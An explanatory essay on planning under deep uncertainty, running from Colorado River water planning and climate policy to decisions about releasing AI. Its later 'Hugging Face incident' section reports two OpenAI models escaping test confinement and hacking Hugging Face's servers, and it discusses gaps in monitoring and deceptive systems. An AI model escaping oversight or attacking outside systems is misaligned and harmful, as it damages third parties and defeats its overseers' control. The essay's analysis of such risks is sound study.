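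The analysts took 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, some from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. They combined these with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation to make 23,508 futures running to 2060. Lempert (2016) counts 26 measures of performance, including energy, recreation and the environment. The analysts searched mainly for failures to meet two goals. Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, should stay above 1,000 feet, and the upper states should pass on at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the lower ones, averaged over ten years.

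Under existing management, the lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the river's natural flow averaged 12.4 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024.

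The states and other interested groups put together four portfolios of remedies. The next table compares them in the futures where the water supply declines.

| Portfolio | Contents | Protection of Lake Mead | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in B or C | Among the best | $5.5–7.5 billion |
| B | Measures chosen for reliable supply | Among the best | $5.5–7.5 billion |
| C | Measures chosen for the environment | Weaker | $4.75–5.25 billion |
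| D | Only measures in both B and C | Limited by the short list | Limited by the short list |

Each portfolio had trigger values for two reservoir levels and for the previous five years of river flow. In the simulations, a manager checked the levels and flow every year. When they fell below the trigger values, the manager started the next measure on a list ranked by cost-effectiveness.

Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50*, report that urban conservation, farm conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. The region went ahead with the measures that planners were least likely to regret. But even the full list of measures was not enough in many of the simulated futures.

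Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later worked out how likely those futures would need to be before the advice changed. He found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30%, the region would probably need more drastic steps, such as new systems of water pricing and trading.

Bloom also simulated how a planner might learn which future she was in. She began in 2012 by assigning a 50% probability to declining supply, 25% to severely declining supply and 25% to everything else. In the simulation, the decline was severe. By 2040 she had ruled out "everything else", but she still wasn't sure that the decline was severe. Bloom therefore suggests acting before the planner is certain. In one version of his plan, the region adds or saves 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030, and raises this to more than 3.6 million in the following decade if the evidence by then points to a severe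 decline.

The bureau used similar methods to prepare new rules for the river, because the existing ones expire at the end of 2026. Western Resource Advocates, a conservation group, says the bureau tested each option in 1,200 scenarios, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. Castle, Fleck and colleagues, who have long experience with the river, praised this treatment of uncertainty as novel.

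The seven states still couldn't agree, and on 21 August 2026 the US Department of the Interior adopted a plan without their agreement. The department will issue new rules every two years until 2036, within wide limits. Annual releases from Lake Powell, for example, can range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*. For 2027 and 2028, the lower states must cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. The National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) puts the cuts at 27.1% for Arizona, 16.7% for Nevada and 10% for California. Nevada sued three days after the decision, arguing among other things that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

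Testing plans against many possible futures can help people who disagree about the future climate agree on a plan. It can't settle who should give up water, because people may dispute that even if they all expect the same drought.

### Climate policy in 100 models

Rennels and colleagues built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when people will be able to remove more carbon dioxide than they emit, and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts with the highest expected welfare, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. They found that the climate policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net emissions in 2050.

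About 80% of the paths ended net emissions later than the 2050 path, and 30% did so after 2100. Under the 2050 path, expected peak warming averaged 2.2°C across the models and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, it averaged 2.6°C and reached up to 5°C.

Fast cuts did well because cutting too little was a much worse mistake than cutting too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high.

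The highest regrets came mainly from models in which warming slows economic growth, so that losses build up year after year. Only one of the five damage estimates works this way. The case for the 2050 path therefore depends heavily on whether that estimate should be included.

The gap of nearly thirty years between this path and the one Rennels and colleagues got by averaging the models is a poor measure of the effect of using regret. The best achievable welfare in each model is fixed, so the candidate path with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. That candidate also ended emissions in 2050, so the gap may be due more to which candidates were compared than to the use of regret.

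They also assumed that governments would pick a path now and never change it. Adding triggers might change the recommendation, because governments could then speed up or slow down as they learned how much damage warming was doing.

### Searching outward from a best guess

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) list info-gap decision theory alongside robust decision making and adaptive pathways as a common method for planning under deep uncertainty. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it. A planner starts with a best guess and a minimum acceptable result, and asks how wrong the guess could be before the plan falls below that minimum:

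robustness = the largest h for which the plan is acceptable at every value within h of the best guess.

The planner then prefers the plan with the highest robustness.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method examines only the area around the best guess, though that guess may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. Suppose the city's best guess for river flow is 100 units. A larger reservoir would prevent shortages at any flow of 85 or more. An emergency water-saving scheme would start when the flow drops below 88 and prevent shortages down to a flow of 40. But with the scheme, the city would run short at flows between 88 and 90, which are too low for the normal supply and too high to start the scheme.

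The reservoir has a robustness of 15 and the scheme 10, so the reservoir ranks higher under info-gap theory. But the scheme works at every flow from 40 to 85, where the reservoir fails.

Ben-Haim replies that the search has no fixed boundary and keeps widening for as long as the plan succeeds. That is true, but the search stops at the first failure, and in this example it never reaches the flows at which the scheme is better. Sniedovich also argues that the calculation is a form of maximin, which Ben-Haim disputes because info-gap theory doesn't require anyone to know the worst case. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics of the search, but how much this matters in practice depends on how reliable the guess is. If the city has good reason to expect a flow near 100, a plan that tolerates errors of up to 15 may be what it needs.

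A RAND analyst would test both plans across the whole range of flows and find the gap between 88 and 90. The city could then close the gap by starting the scheme at 90.

### Who chooses the futures?

Planners who avoid a best guess must choose a range of futures instead, and critics say that this choice acts as a hidden prior. The Bureau of Reclamation calls its approach to the Colorado River non-probabilistic, but it made a judgement about likelihood when it assembled its 400 sequences of river flow. It removed 996 very wet sequences from a collection of 5,600 because it considered such high flows dubious and didn't want them to make the final set wetter. Other people thought the set wasn't dry enough. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports complaints that the flow estimates don't allow for future scarcity caused by climate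 change.

The bureau chose half of its sequences with an algorithm that looks for ones as different as possible from those already in the set. This is a good way to find unusual failures, but it makes extremes more common than in a random sample.

The best reply is that planners should rely on the conditions under which a plan fails and ignore how often it fails in the sample. About 10% of the bureau's 400 sequences have an average flow below 11 million acre-feet a year. A plan that fails whenever the flow is that low would fail in about 40 of them. If the bureau added another 400 sequences that dry, the failure rate would rise to 55%, but the plan would still fail at the same flow. This reply doesn't defend the claim that a plan "succeeds in 90% of futures", because most readers will take the figure for a probability.

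The results also depend on the simulation model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a study in which the recommended carbon tax from an influential climate-economy model was up to about 50% higher with ten-year time steps than with one-year steps. In another study, adding five interacting climate tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raised the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge leaving out climate tipping points. They also had to limit one damage estimate by hand, because it implied that warming could eventually make cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia thousands of times richer.

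Analysts can test plans in several models, as Rennels and colleagues did, but the models may share a mistake. Their 100 models all calculate the cost of cutting emissions with versions of one formula, because few alternatives fitted their method.

Analysts can't test a plan against a future that nobody has thought of. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large enough collection of futures will include one close enough to what actually happens for choosing a plan. They can't check this in advance, and even a million simulations that vary the same ten quantities won't show that an eleventh matters.

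Triggers offer some protection against unforeseen events. A city that starts saving water whenever its reservoir is low will do so whether the cause is a drought, a cracked dam or something its planners never imagined. But this works only if the reservoir falls slowly enough for the city to act and saving water is still a useful response.

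## Decisions about developing and releasing AI

The planners on the Colorado River disagreed about which futures to test, even though they had long records of the river's flow. Companies and governments deciding whether to train or release a powerful AI system have no such records. They have many estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, but some critics think governments should ignore those estimates.

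### The case against the estimates

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a government that restricts AI because of a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability to people who doubt it. Companies and other private decision-makers don't have to meet this standard.

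A record of similar cases could justify a probability estimate. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the answer by 20%. Political events, such as a country leaving the euro, have less similar precedents. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested as precedents the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

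With a reliable theory, people can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never been observed. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to how often large ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

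That leaves personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave less than 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

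They argue that track records can't show which forecasters to believe. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability but never gives a number below 1%. Showing that she is worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They exaggerate the problem by assuming that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that her habit affects only one forecast in a hundred. The stronger part of their argument is that even a good record on other rare events, such as plane crashes and bank failures, might not carry over to AI.

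Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they set this aside because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates.

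They still see a role for forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects. But they conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development, and add that restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that they would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high.

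An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defended the use of numerical probabilities. People who avoid them still use words like "negligible", which listeners interpret in very different ways. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that no invasion would happen. Russia invaded on 24 February.

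This is a good argument for forecasting a war while troops are gathering at a border. It is less persuasive for extinction by 2100, because people agree much less about which events would be warning signs. A forecaster could answer that this is a reason to agree on some warning signs now, as Aaronson proposed.

People may not understand numerical estimates either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

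Another reader pointed out that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, which a single "probability of doom" doesn't measure. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no similar baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The release decision avoids this problem by using separate results for release with and without safeguards, but someone has to estimate them.

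### When a disagreement matters

In the release decision, immediate release is best if the probability of danger is below about 11%, and staged release is best if it is between 11% and about 54%. A forecaster who gives 1% and another who gives 10% differ by a factor of ten, but both would recommend immediate release. A third who gives 15% nearly agrees with the second about the danger, but would recommend staged release.

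The second pair don't risk much by picking the wrong one of these two options. If 10% is right, immediate release is worth 60 points and staged release is worth 57, so using safeguards unnecessarily loses 3 points on average. If 15% is right, they are worth 40 and 50.5, so wrongly leaving safeguards out loses 10.5. Two options are always worth about the same near the point where their ranking changes.

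However, the crossing points depend on the size of the possible loss. If a dangerous technology did 100 times as much harm, the entries would be −30,000 for immediate release and −6,000 for staged release, and the crossing points would fall to about 0.12% and 1.2%. The forecaster who gives 1% would then recommend staged release, and the one who gives 10% would recommend abandonment. The tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and median AI expert, at 3%, would disagree in the same way. So the spread of estimates that troubles Narayanan and Kapoor matters more when the possible loss is very large.

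### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen also distrusts predictions about AI, but he is more optimistic and thinks society should "take the plunge" with the technology. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and nobody can foresee AI's longer-term effects. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. In his view, people who keep arguing about extinction become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated world would keep working.

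Scott Alexander replied to Cowen's essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander looked for a better argument in the essay and considered three possibilities.

Cowen might mean that extinction is unlikely because no invention has ever caused it. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The fact that no alien starship has ever harmed anyone would reassure nobody. Precedents for the opposite view are also easy to find. Alexander suggests, for example, that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it.

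Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1%. But the aliens on the starship could be traders, missionaries or scientists, and listing more harmless possibilities doesn't make the starship any safer.

The remaining possibility is that people should treat a danger as nonexistent until somebody proves it exists. Alexander compares this to early statements, made before anyone had studied the question, that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between humans.

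Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance. This rule is another use of the principle of indifference and has the same weakness as the list of 100 outcomes. He doesn't need it, since he says his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction comes from thinking about AI at length.

Someone who knows nothing about the probability of danger in the release decision can't exclude any value from 0 to 1. Each of the three options is best for some of those values, so her ignorance doesn't favour going ahead or stopping.

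Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander's three readings leave out. He thinks the relative calm of recent decades is about to end anyway, so giving up AI wouldn't preserve it. He also fears that if the United States waits, China will take the lead. If he is right, the society in the release decision can't count on a value of zero for abandonment. But this argument needs predictions too, including that the calm will end soon and that countries won't cooperate. Cowen allows that people can make short-term predictions, though his case for taking the plunge also depends on longer-term benefits. (He is less reckless than the phrase suggests, since he supports work on AI alignment and has funded some of it.)

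*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco 2023) explains why the same uncertainty reassures some people and alarms others. Airliners are safe by default, and a crash usually requires several failures at once. New computer programs usually fail when first run, and fixing one bug often isn't enough. Someone who doesn't know how advanced AI will work may be optimistic if she thinks of it as an airliner and pessimistic if she thinks of it as a new program.

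Suppose her reasoning gives a 1% chance of danger, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that this reasoning is worthless. If she would otherwise expect danger with a probability of 60%, her overall estimate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%,

which is enough to make her choose staged release. If she would otherwise expect 0.1%, her estimate falls to about 0.8%. Doubting her own reasoning can therefore move her estimate in either direction.

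In the comments on Langosco's essay, titotal replied that uncertainty should still count against confident predictions of doom. For AI to destroy or enslave humanity, people have to build systems that could do so, and the systems have to rebel, win, and then kill or enslave everyone. Being about 90% sure that all four steps will happen requires about 97% confidence in each, given the ones before it. Langosco accepted this arithmetic but thought an AI victory pretty certain if the AI was far more capable than humanity, while titotal thought it vastly unlikely, at least in the near future. Arguments about AI capabilities and human defences could help to resolve this specific disagreement.

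### Resilience and the speed of harm

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They prefer this approach to relying on estimates. Their main proposal is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does.

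Governments could protect the free press, fund research on AI risks, hire more technical experts and require developers of high-stakes systems to be more open. They could also build early-warning systems, require companies to report accidents and protect whistleblowers. Many of these measures have been called "no regret" policies because they are expected to help however AI develops.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition between developers and the open release of models. They admit that these policies would help if AI is an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They therefore advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

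Open release is difficult to reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and a government that later changes its mind can't withdraw them.

The proposal also depends on harm arriving slowly. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to do harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

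*AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will be like earlier technologies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded a related point, that attackers can use a new AI system without first reorganizing a company around it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't slow attackers down, and the danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

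They are fairly hopeful about computer security because programs that search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and defenders have used these freely available tools to fix their own systems. But they accept that AI may disrupt the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would then be at real risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on powerful AI can delay the spread of new capabilities by a few months at most, because openly released models are only months behind the best ones. Even that delay can be useful. Suppose hospitals need 12 months to repair their software, and a restriction keeps a new capability from attackers for four. The hospitals are then exposed for eight months. If funding shortens the repair time to six months, they are exposed for two months with the restriction and six without it. Narayanan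 and Kapoor agree that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

They also explain why governments have done so little to improve resilience. Improving it requires legislators, agencies and many other organizations to work together, whereas the US executive branch can restrict AI companies on its own. Relying on resilience alone is therefore risky if dangerous capabilities arrive soon. *Radical Optionality* starts from similar uncertainty about AI and argues that governments need to begin building the capacity to oversee it now, because this will take years.

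### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models caused harm before anyone had adopted them. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, reports that two of the company's models escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. She calls this the first known cyber attack that AI conceived, designed and carried out.

OpenAI's testing arrangements depended on the assumption that a model couldn't reach systems outside the test. When that one assumption failed, the arrangements no longer gave protection, as had happened with SIKE.

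Judgements of likelihood had also left gaps in monitoring. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. That work was internal use of its most advanced models and major runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

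After the incident, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), Sol was one of the models involved in the breach, and OpenAI has deactivated another of them. OpenAI also began changing its networks so that a single compromised program wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

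An earlier precaution had made Hugging Face harder to defend. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the company couldn't use the leading American models against the attack and had to use Chinese ones. To keep attackers from using the American models, the Trump administration had required US companies to limit the models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release.

Safety policies usually contain little about what happens after prevention fails. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards but few arrangements for responding to a crisis together. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. If such a registry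 had covered an attack of this kind, it might have shown that Hugging Face would need access to better models.

### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI. In August 2026, OpenAI placed it on the other side for GPT-6 Astra, a model that had not been involved in the July incident.

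On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI didn't say that Astra could do this. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

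This was worst-case reasoning, since OpenAI acted on the least favourable possibility that its tests left open. It applied the same reasoning to alarms from its monitoring system. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A forecaster might defend the same rule. When one such alarm in 100 is real, pausing every time is worthwhile if a real breach would do more than 100 times as much harm as a pause. Unlike a worst-case reasoner, the forecaster would reconsider if real breaches turned out to be much rarer.

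On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". This resembles requiring a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much evidence would be enough.

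*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and says the company greatly strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity.

The worst-case assumption affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but even after the assumption was confirmed, OpenAI released the model with safeguards rather than abandoning it. To decide this, it had to judge how likely the safeguards were to work and whether the benefits justified the remaining risk. It had argued in August that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

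OpenAI was also judging a matter in which it had a stake. On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, one of its executives called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026).

### Competition between developers

OpenAI's competitor Anthropic changed its policy for a different reason. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

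Mengesha describes a similar provision that would let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. He approves of stating such conditions openly, but points out that this one relaxes a commitment and doesn't reduce the harm if something goes wrong.

A company can make this change without believing that AI has become any safer. Suppose two companies both put the probability of danger at 15%. The result is worth 50.5 points to society if both release their systems in stages, but 40 if either releases immediately, because one system without safeguards is enough to cause the harm. Each company cares about this result, but also gains 5 points for itself by releasing immediately.

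A company that expects its rival to use safeguards will use them too, because 50.5 is more than 40 + 5. If it expects its rival to release immediately, it will release immediately too, because its own safeguards would no longer protect society and 45 is more than 40. Both companies would prefer that they both use safeguards, but each will use them only if it trusts the other to do so. If the private gain were more than 10.5 points, each would release immediately regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

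A credible way to check what rivals are doing may be enough if the problem is trust. But if companies gain too much by going ahead without safeguards, somebody has to penalize those that do. Mandatory rules such as those Lehane wants could impose such penalties within one country.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. These tools would be useful even to people who don't want a slowdown now, because they would make one possible later.

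Mengesha's registry could provide some of the trust, because companies would know how their rivals planned to respond. He also suggests that companies put up money that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers. He expects resistance, since fixed triggers limit managers' freedom under competitive pressure. He cites experiments in which people pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. AI developers don't know exactly where the dangerous thresholds are either.

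### Funding, release, pauses and irreversible steps

The next table compares what three approaches recommend. The worst-case column leaves far-fetched scenarios aside.

| | Guard against the worst case | Maximize expected value | Build resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Start with defences against the most harmful scenarios | Fund whatever prevents the most expected harm for the money | Fund research and defences that help at any level of risk |
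| Staged release | Use safeguards unless developers can rule out serious harm | Use safeguards if the danger is above the crossing point | Voluntary testing can give defenders time |
| Pauses | Stop until catastrophe is no longer a realistic possibility | Stop if the benefits of waiting exceed the cost | Governments shouldn't restrict development |
| Irreversible steps | Avoid them if the worst result is catastrophic | Count the lost chance to learn as a cost | Release open models cautiously and be ready to change course |

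Advocates of the two approaches agree most about funding. Early-warning systems, accident reporting and better protection for hospitals would be useful if AI turned out to be very dangerous, and would still have some value if it didn't. Advocates may disagree about how much to spend, but they can start without settling the probability of extinction.

They also broadly agree that people should test powerful models before releasing them, but they disagree about who should be able to stop a release. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a licensing system would expand with each new technology. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government later abandoned these attempts, which could have held back online banking and shopping.

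For a forecaster, the value of a pause often depends on what people can learn from it. Suppose the probability of danger is 10%, so that immediate release is worth 60 points. A pause would allow the safety trial from the first section, which a harmless technology passes nine times in ten and a dangerous one half the time. The society would release immediately after a pass and in stages after a failure. Its expected result is

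(0.81 × 100 − 0.05 × 300) + (0.09 × 70 − 0.05 × 60) = 69.3.

The pause is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses less than 9.3 points. If nobody runs a trial or improves the safeguards during the pause, the society has delayed the benefits for nothing. A forecaster and a worst-case reasoner could both support a pause like OpenAI's, which lasted two weeks and was used to strengthen and test its research environments.

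Irreversible steps need more caution, because people can't use what they learn afterwards. Alexander illustrates this in another essay on Astral Codex Ten with a gambler who has $1,000 and predicts coin tosses correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar she bets becomes $1.50 on average, so she maximizes her expected winnings by betting everything on every toss. After five tosses she would have about $7,600 on average, but there is a 76% chance she would have nothing. If she instead follows a rule called Kelly betting and bets half her money each time, she will typically gain about 14% per toss and always have money left to bet.

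He thinks most technologies are good bets for society, and that society can recover when one goes wrong, as it did after leaded petrol. A technology that could destroy the world is different because society would be betting everything.

The Kelly rule treats losing everything as infinitely bad, so it would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination had a minuscule chance of creating a deadly new disease, and he would find it depressing if nobody ever built advanced AI. So he still needs a rough probability to decide which irreversible steps are worth taking.

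Refusing a technology can also do lasting harm. Alexander agrees with Aaronson that activists who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s made the world more dependent on fossil fuels, although they believed they were protecting it. A society that delays AI could likewise lose medical advances or defences against other dangers. But it could usually end the delay later, whereas it could not recall a model once thousands of people had copied its weights.
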